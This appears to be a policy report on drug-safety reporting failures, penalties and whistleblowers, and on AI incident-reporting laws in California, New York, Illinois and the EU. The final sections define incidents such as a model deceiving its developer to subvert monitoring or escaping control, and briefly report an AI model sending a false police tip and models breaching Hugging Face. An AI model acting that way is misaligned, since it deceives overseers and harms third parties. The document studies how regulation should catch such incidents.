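Outside researchers brought the risk to public attention in May 2007. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher in patients taking Avandia. *Thiazolidinediones*, a later review of this class of drugs, gives a plausible range of 3% to 98% for that increase.

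Nissen had asked GSK for data on individual patients, but the company would provide it only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis. He rejected that condition and used published and unpublished summaries instead. This account comes from the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), which drew on more than 250,000 pages of documents from GSK, the FDA and others.

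The committee's staff also reported that one of the journal's peer reviewers, a paid consultant to GSK, faxed the company a confidential copy of the paper the day after Nissen submitted it. A GSK statistician checked the analysis and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". On 8 May GSK's head of research told other executives that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all found similar increases in risk, of 30% to 43%. After publication, GSK publicly attacked the study.

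The FDA already had much of this information. It told Congress in 2007 that GSK had sent it a pooled analysis of 42 trials in August 2006. Doctors and patients learned of the 43% figure from a journal nine months later. A reporting duty could not have prevented that delay, because GSK had already reported to the FDA, which had not yet decided what to tell the public.

GSK rejected the Senate staff's conclusions, pointing out that none of the randomised trials it considered had shown a statistically significant link with heart attacks. In July 2007, however, an FDA advisory panel had voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk. FDA scientists estimated that Avandia was associated with about 83,000 extra heart attacks since its launch. The agency added warnings to the label in 2007. In September 2010 the European Medicines Agency recommended taking the drug off the market, and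 the United States restricted its use around the same time, according to PharmTech.

Researchers later re-examined the individual cases in RECORD, a large GSK trial of Avandia, and confirmed the trial's original, more reassuring results, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA lifts some restrictions on diabetes drug Avandia*. The FDA lifted its prescribing restrictions in November 2013. The FDA (2015) then ended the remaining safety programme, saying that the data had not shown a higher risk of heart attack than with two standard diabetes drugs.

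*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) reports more mixed results for rosiglitazone, Avandia's generic name, using individual records for 21,156 patients in 33 trials. The odds of heart failure were 54% higher with the drug, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of a heart attack were 17% higher, with a range from 8% lower to 51% higher, and the increase shrank to 9% when the analysis included trials with only summary data. Nissen and Wolski were therefore right to worry about the heart, but their figure for heart attacks was probably too high.

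The patient records also contained more heart attacks than GSK's summaries in 26 of the 29 trials where the researchers could compare the two. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone concealed cases, but a regulator that relies on a company's summaries could underestimate a risk even if the company files them all on time.

### The integrity agreement and executives' pay

GSK also signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the US health department. Companies usually sign these agreements to avoid being excluded from Medicare and other public health programmes, which would ruin most drug makers.

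Under the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, every member of GSK's board had to sign a yearly resolution stating that, to the best of their knowledge, the company had an effective compliance programme. Senior executives had to certify that their own departments were following the rules. Anyone who couldn't do so had to explain why in writing. These requirements make it harder for an executive to claim later that someone else was responsible for safety reporting.

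The agreement also let GSK recover up to three years of an executive's bonuses and share awards. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported that this was the first use of such a provision in a federal health fraud settlement. The provision applied to current and former executives who committed significant misconduct, or who knew or should have known about repeated misconduct by their staff. To make recovery easier, GSK had to hold back 10% of each executive's annual bonus for three years, or 25% for the most senior group.

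But GSK decided "in its sole discretion" whether to take the money. A committee of its senior executives made the decision, and the board had to ratify it for the top group. The inspector general could ask for a review and received a yearly account of the results, but could not order a recovery. Executives might well be reluctant to take three years' bonuses from a colleague.

The agreement was mainly about marketing. GSK had to notify the inspector general of probable violations of FDA promotion rules, but the definition did not mention the FDA's safety reporting rules, which the separate plea agreement covered. According to *Acting Assistant Attorney General for the Civil Division Stuart F. Delery Speaks*, GSK had to tell the Justice Department about probable reporting violations for five years, and pay $20,000 for each day that such a disclosure or a certification was late.

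Prosecutors charged no executives in the Avandia case. Pink Sheet's *GSK's DoJ Settlement Requires Execs To Forfeit Bonuses If Misconduct Occurs* said at the time that GSK's officers seemed unlikely to face individual liability. In the Lilly case, prosecutors did charge an executive, although the company's fine was trivial.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will withhold bad news when

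C > p × F

where C is what it would lose by reporting, p is the probability that someone discovers the omission, and F is the penalty if they do. A fine of $100 million with a 10% chance of discovery deters no more than a certain fine of $10 million.

Avandia's sales give a rough idea of C. They were $2.2 billion in the United States in 2006 (Imaging Technology News) and had fallen to $1.2 billion by the end of 2008 (Ortutay, 2010, *Senate report*). If a company in GSK's position could delay a fall of that size by one year, and 60 cents of each dollar of sales was profit, reporting a year earlier would cost it $600 million. The 60 cents is a guess, but drugs are usually cheap to make once they are on the market.

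GSK's criminal fine for the missing data was $242.6 million, or about 40 days of Avandia's US sales in 2006. The fine alone would not have deterred GSK even if the company had been certain of getting caught, but the calculation changes if it also expects to pay for misleading doctors and injuring patients. GSK reportedly offered $460 million to settle about 10,000 injury claims, according to Cardiovascular Business' *GSK reportedly settles 10,000 Avandia liability claims for $460M*.

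| Penalties the company expects | Total | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine for missing data | $243 million | More than 100% |
| Fine and Avandia civil settlement | $900 million | 67% |
| Fine, civil settlement and injury claims | $1,360 million | 44% |

The last row probably overstates the deterrent, because a company that reported honestly would still face some injury claims. Penalties also come late. GSK paid its fine five years after its last omission, so it would have had the use of the money in the meantime.

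This calculation applies to withholding the heart risk itself, but GSK did not plead guilty to that. Reporting that a study had started would hardly have reduced Avandia's sales, and the FDA had the data anyway. A company weighing only costs would have filed those entries, because it had almost nothing to lose. GSK's omissions therefore look more like carelessness than calculation, and better record-keeping might have prevented them at less expense than a larger fine.

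Fixed limits on penalties become less effective over time. A limit of $1,000 per offence was trivial for Lilly in 1985, and the limit of $1 million per violation in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, would be small compared with the revenue from a product like Avandia. A limit set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU's rules for drug companies, rises as the company grows.

Executives' financial incentives may also differ from their employer's. For example, an executive who earns $1 million a year in performance pay might lose a year of it if bad news came out. If staying silent carries a 25% chance that the company later takes back three years' pay, the expected loss is $750,000, which is still less than the $1 million lost through disclosure. The chance would have to exceed one in three for silence to be the worse choice financially. Recovering pay is a better deterrent than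 a fine that only shareholders bear, but it works poorly when discovery is unlikely or the committee is lenient.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed making law enforcement cheaper by having people who report their own violations pay slightly less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent.

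Suppose the fine for hiding a batch of unsent reports is $10 million and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding them. A company that stays silent would pay $3 million on average. If the regulator lowers the fine to $2.9 million for companies that come forward, they will do so. They still have nearly as much reason to avoid the violation, because it costs them $2.9 million instead of an expected $3 million. The regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that confess and can spend its time on the others.

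Reducing penalties for companies that come forward suits problems like Novo Nordisk's discovery in April 2024 that its staff had been rejecting reportable cases. It works much less well for a hidden danger, because a company that discloses one also loses sales. The company comes forward only if the reduced penalty and the lost profits together are less than the penalty it expects for silence. In the Avandia example, it would lose $600 million by disclosing, so even a complete pardon for the missing reports would not be enough unless it expected a penalty of more than $600 million for silence.

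The discount also gives companies little reason to confess if the FDA seldom punishes late reporting. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports reducing the fine, but not waiving it entirely, as the European Commission did for Roche. If confession always cancels the penalty, a company can neglect its reports and confess whenever an inspection looks likely.

### Rewarding companies that do not look

If the law punishes a company only for harm it knew about and did not report, the company can avoid punishment by not finding out. Suppose a safety study costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $600 million in lost profits. An honest company can expect the study to cost it $200 million on average, including lost profits. If it skips the study, it loses nothing unless someone else discovers the danger.

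Raising the fine for concealment would not solve this, because it would give a dishonest company another reason not to run the study. Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that companies may learn more about their products' dangers if they can keep quiet about bad results, and that voluntary disclosure can sometimes leave the public better off than mandatory disclosure.

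That seems a poor trade-off for medicines, because patients don't benefit when a company knows about a danger and keeps it to itself. It is better to require companies to look for dangers and to penalise them if they don't. Drug regulators do this partly by ordering studies and inspecting the places where reports might arrive. Roche's unread insurance records illustrate why the inspections are necessary.

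A company can comply with an order to study a drug's safety without learning much. In 2000, European regulators asked for a long-term study of Avandia's effect on the heart, which became the RECORD trial. According to the Senate Finance Committee's staff, GSK had known since at least 2004 that the trial was too small to settle the question, and inconclusive results could have suited its marketing. RECORD still had some value, because it later helped persuade the FDA to relax its restrictions on Avandia. But a regulator that orders a study should specify the smallest risk the study must be able to detect.

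### Whether the settlements changed conduct

Both companies faced other federal cases. Lilly pleaded guilty in 2005 over its promotion of the osteoporosis drug Evista and agreed to pay $36 million in all, the Department of Justice announced. In 2009 it agreed to plead guilty again and pay $1.415 billion over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, according to the department's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion to Resolve Allegations*. In 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over faulty manufacturing in Puerto Rico, and the deal totaled $750 million, according to the department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*. Pink Sheet's *GSK's Deal With DoJ Is Fourth In Eight Years* (2011) counted the Avandia settlement as the company's fourth with the department in eight years.

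Delery said he had heard for far too long that the drug industry saw such settlements as "the cost of doing business". The record is consistent with that view but is poor evidence about safety reporting. The later Lilly cases concerned marketing, and the Puerto Rico case concerned manufacturing. GSK's Avandia omissions ended in 2007, so they can't show that it ignored the lesson of its 2010 settlement.

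There is very little evidence on how penalties affect reporting specifically. Pfizer's late reporting got worse after FDA inspectors cited it in 2004 and 2006, but those citations carried no fine. The large study of late reports did not compare companies before and after a prosecution. A proper test would need inspectors to count unsent reports before and after a settlement, both at the company that settled and at similar companies that had not been prosecuted. No such study appears to have been published.

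Some of GSK's changes are easier to see, though the settlement may not have caused them. The company stopped paying its US sales representatives according to sales in their own territories, but it had adopted that policy before it signed the integrity agreement. It also promised to publish all its studies in humans, including those with unfavourable results. By the 2020 analysis, outside researchers could obtain the kind of patient records that Nissen could not get on acceptable terms in 2007. The Justice Department's list of GSK's main commitments does not include access to patient records, so GSK may have gone further than it had to.

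## Employees who reported: Guidant's Ancure graft and Takeda's Actos

Seven employees of the medical device maker Guidant wrote an anonymous letter to the FDA in October 2000. Within six months the company admitted that it had failed to file more than 2,600 reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. In 2010 Helen Ge, a doctor who had reviewed adverse events for the drug company Takeda, accused it in court of disguising serious cases. Judges dismissed her lawsuits without deciding whether she was right. The FDA could check Guidant's files, but Ge had sued under a law against false bills and could not show which bills were false.

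### The Ancure letter

EndoVascular Technologies, a Californian subsidiary of the device company Guidant, sold the Ancure graft to treat aneurysms in the abdominal aorta, the body's main artery. The delivery system that put the graft in place sometimes got stuck inside the patient. The surgeon might then have to open the abdomen and cut into the aorta to remove it.

The company sold 7,632 of the devices between September 1999 and March 2001 and filed 172 reports about them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003). It failed to report another 2,628 incidents, including 12 deaths and 57 emergency conversions to open surgery. The filed reports therefore showed about 2 incidents for every 100 devices sold, when the true figure was about 37.

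Unlike Roche, EndoVascular could not claim to have overlooked a source of safety reports. As a condition of approval, it had to keep a sales representative in the operating room for every Ancure procedure, and its staff repeatedly tabulated the failures and sent the results to company officials.

The sales representatives also taught surgeons to free a stuck device by breaking its handle and pulling out the catheters one at a time. Nobody had tested the technique or trained the surgeons to use it. The company had to report conversions to open surgery, so avoiding one also meant avoiding a report. After a patient died in an operation where the surgeon had broken the handle, a group of employees concluded that the FDA had to know. The company didn't tell the agency, and its representatives kept describing the technique.

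Employees had already tried to raise the problem internally. Early in 2000, after about a dozen of them met, an engineer emailed a superior to propose testing the technique and reporting it to the FDA, according to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*. The company did some testing but did not report the technique at that time.

That July, an FDA inspector visited and asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company gave him a list of 55, knowing there had been hundreds. Three months later, the seven employees wrote their letter to Guidant's chief compliance officer and sent the FDA a copy. The company began an internal investigation, which found that some of the employees' complaints were accurate. In March 2001, it told the FDA about the missing reports and suspended sales.

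Copying the FDA probably made a large difference, because Guidant's managers could no longer handle the complaint privately, as they had with the engineer's email. But the seven may not have been the only people who alerted the agency. The FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office.

In June 2003 EndoVascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies. Nine were for selling misbranded devices, a charge based on its deliberate failure to report, and the tenth was for the false list of 55 complaints. It paid $92.4 million, including $49 million to settle civil claims that Medicare, Medicaid and the veterans' health programme had paid for the devices.

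Prosecutors had not alleged intent in the Oraflex case. At EndoVascular, employees could describe deception they had witnessed, and the FBI agent in charge credited them with much of the investigation's success.

The FDA let Ancure back on the market with new warnings and instructions, and it was still on sale when the company pleaded guilty. The missing reports therefore mattered mainly to patients deciding whether to have the operation and to surgeons preparing for what might go wrong. Guidant faced another reporting case in 2010, when it pleaded guilty to withholding information about failures in its implanted heart devices and agreed to pay more than $296 million, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty*.

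### What Helen Ge alleged

Ge worked for Takeda as a contract physician from September 2008 to January 2010. She reviewed adverse event cases, judging how serious each event was, whether the drug had caused it and whether it suggested that new warnings were needed. Her cases involved the diabetes drug Actos, a gout drug and two acid reflux drugs.

Lynch's (2013) appeal judgment in *United States ex rel. Ge v. Takeda Pharmaceutical Company Limited* summarises Ge's allegations. She said that Takeda had asked her to misreport cases of heart failure, kidney failure, pancreatic cancer and bladder cancer in patients taking Actos, and that she had sometimes complied after objecting. For the other three drugs, she said that Takeda had pressed her to call events "non-serious" or unrelated to the drug so that it could avoid the 15-day deadline. She also alleged that Takeda officials sometimes changed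 her assessments themselves, and that the company ended her contract when she complained.

No court tested these allegations. Some of the alleged conduct, such as calling events unrelated to avoid the 15-day deadline, would clearly break the rules if true. Other allegations are less clear-cut. In his earlier ruling in *United States ex rel. Ge v. Takeda Pharmaceutical Company Limited*, the trial judge, Saylor, describes an allegation that Takeda failed to report hundreds of heart failure cases as serious when the patient had neither died nor been hospitalised. Whether such a case is serious depends on medical judgement. Honest doctors could disagree about some of them, but hundreds of decisions in the company's favour would still deserve an inspector's attention.

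Lynch noted that Takeda had filed reports and that Ge did not specifically allege that any of the events had gone completely unreported to the FDA. Ge's complaint was mainly about late and misclassified reports. In June 2011, a year after she first sued, the FDA warned that taking Actos for more than a year might increase the risk of bladder cancer. The warning shows that she had raised an important subject, but it does not show that Takeda had hidden cases.

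### Suing on the government's behalf

Ge used the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. It lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out the procedure:

1. The relator files a complaint under seal, so the defendant does not see it, and gives the government the supporting evidence.
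2. The government has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time.
3. It either takes over the case or declines, in which case the relator may continue alone.
4. If the case succeeds, the relator usually gets 15% to 25% of the money if the government took over, and 25% to 30% if it did not.

The defendant can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. If false bills cost Medicare $10 million, the company could owe $30 million before penalties, and a relator whose case the government took over would usually get $4.5 million to $7.5 million.

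Relators don't have to be employees. James Allen, a patient with one of Guidant's defective heart devices, brought a suit that the government joined in 2011. He received $2.25 million from a $30 million settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million*. His 7.5% share was below the usual minimum, possibly because the Act caps the share at 10% when a case rests mainly on information that is already public.

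These private suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they were unconstitutional because the people who bring them act as government officers without being properly appointed. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, but it told the judge to consider whether the suits leave the executive branch with too little control over law enforcement, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. Three Supreme Court justices have invited scrutiny of the issue.

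### Why missing reports rarely make a false bill

The government declined to join Ge's suits. Saylor dismissed both in November 2012, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld his decision in December 2013.

Ge lost because federal courts require anyone who alleges fraud to give particulars, which under the False Claims Act must include the false claims. Takeda had not billed the government itself, but Ge argued that the company's conduct had led patients and doctors to submit false claims. In an earlier case that the First Circuit called close, the whistleblower had named eight medical providers and given rough dates, places and amounts. Ge offered only the federal government's total spending on Actos, which ran into billions of dollars. After losing, she produced an economist's estimate of how many claims Takeda's conduct had caused, along with eight statements that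 patients would not have claimed for Actos if they had known about the cancer risk. The court held that this evidence came too late.

Saylor accepted that Ge had described a "fraud-on-the-FDA", but he gave another reason for dismissing her suits, which a better-prepared relator would find harder to overcome. The FDA doesn't have to withdraw a drug's approval when a company fails to report. Proper reporting was therefore not a condition of payment, and Medicare might well have kept paying for Actos even if the FDA had known everything.

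The First Circuit did not rule on that point. The Justice Department told the court that a reporting failure could support a case only in "rare circumstances", but that Saylor had gone too far if he meant it never could. FDA Law Blog's *The Worm Turns* (2013) said this standard might rule out many such suits.

Suppose a company hides 30 cases of liver failure. An employee who can show that the FDA would have taken the drug off the market has a fair argument that the government should not have paid for any later prescriptions. But if the FDA would only have added a warning to the label, most doctors might have kept prescribing the drug, and it would be hard to identify the prescriptions that the warning would have prevented. Reports of harm lead to new warnings much more often than to withdrawals, so the Act works worst for the most common kind of concealment.

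Some cases have overcome this problem. Dentists who used a cement made by Dentsply, a dental manufacturer, complained to the company of cracked crowns and fractured teeth, but it filed no reports. A whistleblower sued, and in 2003 Dentsply agreed to pay $600,000, according to the FDA. The buyers were the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Their contracts required suppliers to follow FDA rules, which made it much easier to argue that the bills were false.

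The Justice Department's *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million* describes a 2021 settlement in which the government contended that St. Jude, a heart device maker, had not told the FDA about injuries and a death that would have led to a recall. Ge's case lacked this kind of link to payment.

Prosecutors can punish a failure to report without finding a false bill, as they did with Ancure. In 2026 a former executive of ExThera, which made a blood filter for cancer patients, agreed to plead guilty to failing to file adverse event reports with intent to mislead the FDA, according to the Justice Department's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*. But an employee can't bring a criminal charge. Saylor suggested that Ge should have petitioned the FDA to act against Takeda. A petition would have put the matter before people who understood it, but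 the FDA could have declined to act.

### What happened to 26 whistleblowers

The best evidence on how drug industry whistleblowers fare comes from Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. They identified 42 relators in 17 federal cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them, 22 of whom had worked for the company they reported.

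Of those 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Twelve said their employer had dismissed their concerns and told them to follow orders, while four were told that the conduct was legal. Sixteen had noticed the problem after joining the company or moving to a new job within it. This suggests that longer-serving colleagues had become used to the conduct, though they may also have had more to lose by objecting.

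Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a False Claims Act suit. The others had consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued after encouragement from family or friends. The relators gave these motives, and some gave more than one:

- personal integrity (11)
- protecting public health (7)
- bringing wrongdoers to justice (7)
- protecting themselves from blame (5)

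All 26 said that the prospect of money had not motivated them. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), which defends companies against these suits, found this hard to believe, citing awards of $155.6 million to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that had reported several drug makers. One company's awards are weak evidence of why an employee comes forward, but people like to describe their motives in a flattering way, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledged. The money may also matter to someone who isn't seeking it, because a lawyer is more likely to take a case that could pay.

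Eighteen of the 22 insiders said their company had pressured them. Some lost their jobs, and others were threatened, offered bribes or given worse sales territories. At least eight described severe financial harm, and 13 relators reported stress-related health problems. After the settlements, only two of the insiders still worked in the drug industry, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs.

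The cases took an average of 4.9 years. The relators received a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt that what they had done was important.

Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed only whistleblowers whose cases the government had joined and recovered money in, so the average whistleblower probably does worse. Most of the cases concerned marketing or prices. A few included allegations about hidden side effects, but none was mainly about unsent adverse event reports. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens to people who report their employers than of how often employees reveal missing safety reports.

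### What employees know and what they need

Inspectors depend heavily on the records a company gives them. The inspector who visited EndoVascular asked the right question and still got an answer that only someone inside the company could have immediately recognised as false. Employees can also explain how a record was produced. If Ge's account is accurate, an inspector who opened one of her cases might have seen only an event marked "non-serious". Ge could have told the inspector that she had classified it as serious and that a manager had changed the classification.

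Employees can also miss a problem, as they did at Roche, or misread what they see. They are most useful when they can tell an inspector where to look and the inspector can check the records independently.

Anonymity worked well for the Ancure letter because the FDA could confirm the missing reports without knowing who wrote it. Staying anonymous would have been much harder for Ge, since few people would have known how she had assessed a particular case. Complaining internally first also makes an employee easier to identify. Some of the relators in the 2010 study had filed their suits under seal, but their earlier complaints made them obvious suspects. Going straight to the regulator would be safer for the employee, but would deny an honest company the chance to correct its own mistake. Complaining to the company and the regulator at the same time, as the Ancure employees did, is a reasonable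 compromise if the employee can stay anonymous.

The person who receives the complaint should understand the reporting rules and be able to demand records. A court hearing a False Claims Act case is a poor substitute, because it must determine whether the government paid a false bill before it can address a missing report. These cases are also slow. Ge's first complaint stayed under seal from June 2010 until early 2012. The Justice Department can share a sealed complaint with other agencies, but doctors prescribing Actos could not read Ge's during that time.

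Whistleblowers also need protection that covers the complaint they make. Under the False Claims Act, an employee or contractor who suffers retaliation can get their job back and twice their lost pay, but only if the retaliation was for trying to stop false claims. Someone who complains about unsent safety reports without connecting them to government payments may not qualify. Laws meant to encourage reports of safety failures, including the AI laws that now have whistleblower clauses, should protect anyone who reasonably believes the company has broken its reporting duty. Even then, it is hard to prove that a rival firm withdrew a job offer because the old employer quietly phoned them.

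That is the best argument for a reward. Suppose that leaving the industry would cost an employee $1.5 million over a career. A $3 million award would more than cover the loss, but if only one case in three succeeds, the expected award is $1 million, which is less than the loss. The Ancure employees show that some people will report anyway, since they wrote anonymously, which makes a reward hard to claim. Money may matter more for the work that follows a report, on which one relator estimated spending thousands of hours.

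The First Circuit noted that the False Claims Act's rewards also attract "parasitic" suits from people who rely on public information. The Act ties the reward to what the government overpaid, which may have little to do with how dangerous the concealment was. Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty for unsent reports would be a better incentive, but for drugs that share would seldom be worth much, because the FDA usually responds to reporting failures with letters instead of fines.

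## What the law now requires AI developers to report

Three US states and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US has no equivalent federal law, though the White House has told developers to report incidents and federal agencies have published voluntary guidance.

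The state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

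### The four kinds of incident in California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
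- Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion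 or theft if a human did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

These thresholds are very high. If an unsupervised AI agent broke into a hospital chain's computers and wiped its billing records, at a cost of $200 million but with no injuries, the developer probably wouldn't have to tell California unless the model had also deceived the developer. A developer also doesn't have to report that a foreign spy agency has stolen its model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet. A drug company, by contrast, must send an expedited report when a single patient is hospitalized with a reaction that isn't on the label.

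Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone comes to harm, and it requires deception, so it may not cover a model that openly ignores its instructions. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and has a commercial interest in deciding that it didn't. For drugs on sale, US law generally avoids this problem by requiring companies to report adverse events whether or not they think the drug caused them.

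The duty also covers only frontier models. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report equally serious incidents caused by smaller models. A developer that found a way to build equally capable models with less computing power could therefore stop reporting incidents involving them. By January 2027 and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

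### Deadlines, secrecy and fines in California

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The office's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to include the date the developer discovered the incident. Unless the office adds it, nobody will be able to tell from the reports whether they were filed on time. Researchers could measure lateness in drug reports only because each report included the date the company received the information.

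A short first report is sensible when a developer has only a few days to write it, but SB 53 never requires a fuller one that explains the cause. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, whereas drug companies must investigate and send a follow-up within 15 days of learning anything new.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Drug companies file periodic reports on a similar schedule, but those reports list problems that have already occurred rather than possible future ones.

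The legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense for a report that describes an unfixed weakness, but the exemption has no end date. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

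From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models and few events will meet the definition, so there may be little to aggregate. If there were only two incidents in a year, the office would struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved.

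Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and it is negligible for the biggest.

The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised to search its logs every week and then didn't could face a fine. But SB 53 does not specify how thorough these commitments must be, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep them minimal.

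### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

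The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief condition should stop a developer from gaining time by delaying its determination, as a drug trial sponsor can under the FDA's 15-day rule.

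Neither test helps if nobody at the company has noticed the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A false tip would not be a critical safety incident, but even if it had been, the two months before Anthropic noticed would not have counted against the company in any of the three states.

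New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A widely used chatbot will almost certainly have users there, so from January most developers will in practice have three days to report an incident, and California's 15-day limit will matter much less.

A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general has to sue to impose the penalty, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The first yearly summary is due in 2028. The new office that will run the scheme can write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident, whereas SB 53 gives California's office no such general power.

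Large developers must also register with New York and name three contacts for the state's questions. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In Europe, every drug company needs a qualified person who is responsible for the reporting system itself, which is a bigger job than the contacts have.

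Illinois followed in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it was the first state to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident and sets the same maximum penalties as New York. Developers must report within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and are also exempt from public records requests. The first yearly summary is due by January 2029.

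Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

However, the auditor has to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and incident reporting is in a different section. The auditor would probably still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that. But the law doesn't tell auditors to compare a developer's logs with the reports it sent, which is how FDA inspectors found the deaths that Novo Nordisk had not reported.

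### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

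An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to at least one death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Harm to property does not have to reach a billion dollars to qualify.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and also apply if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm:

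- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A developer has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread while the developer investigates, and because it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should include an analysis of the root cause, which none of the state laws requires.

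A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey Article 55, but can show that it complies in another way. This could matter for cyberattacks, which the code lists but the Act's definition covers only when they lead to one of the harms above. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

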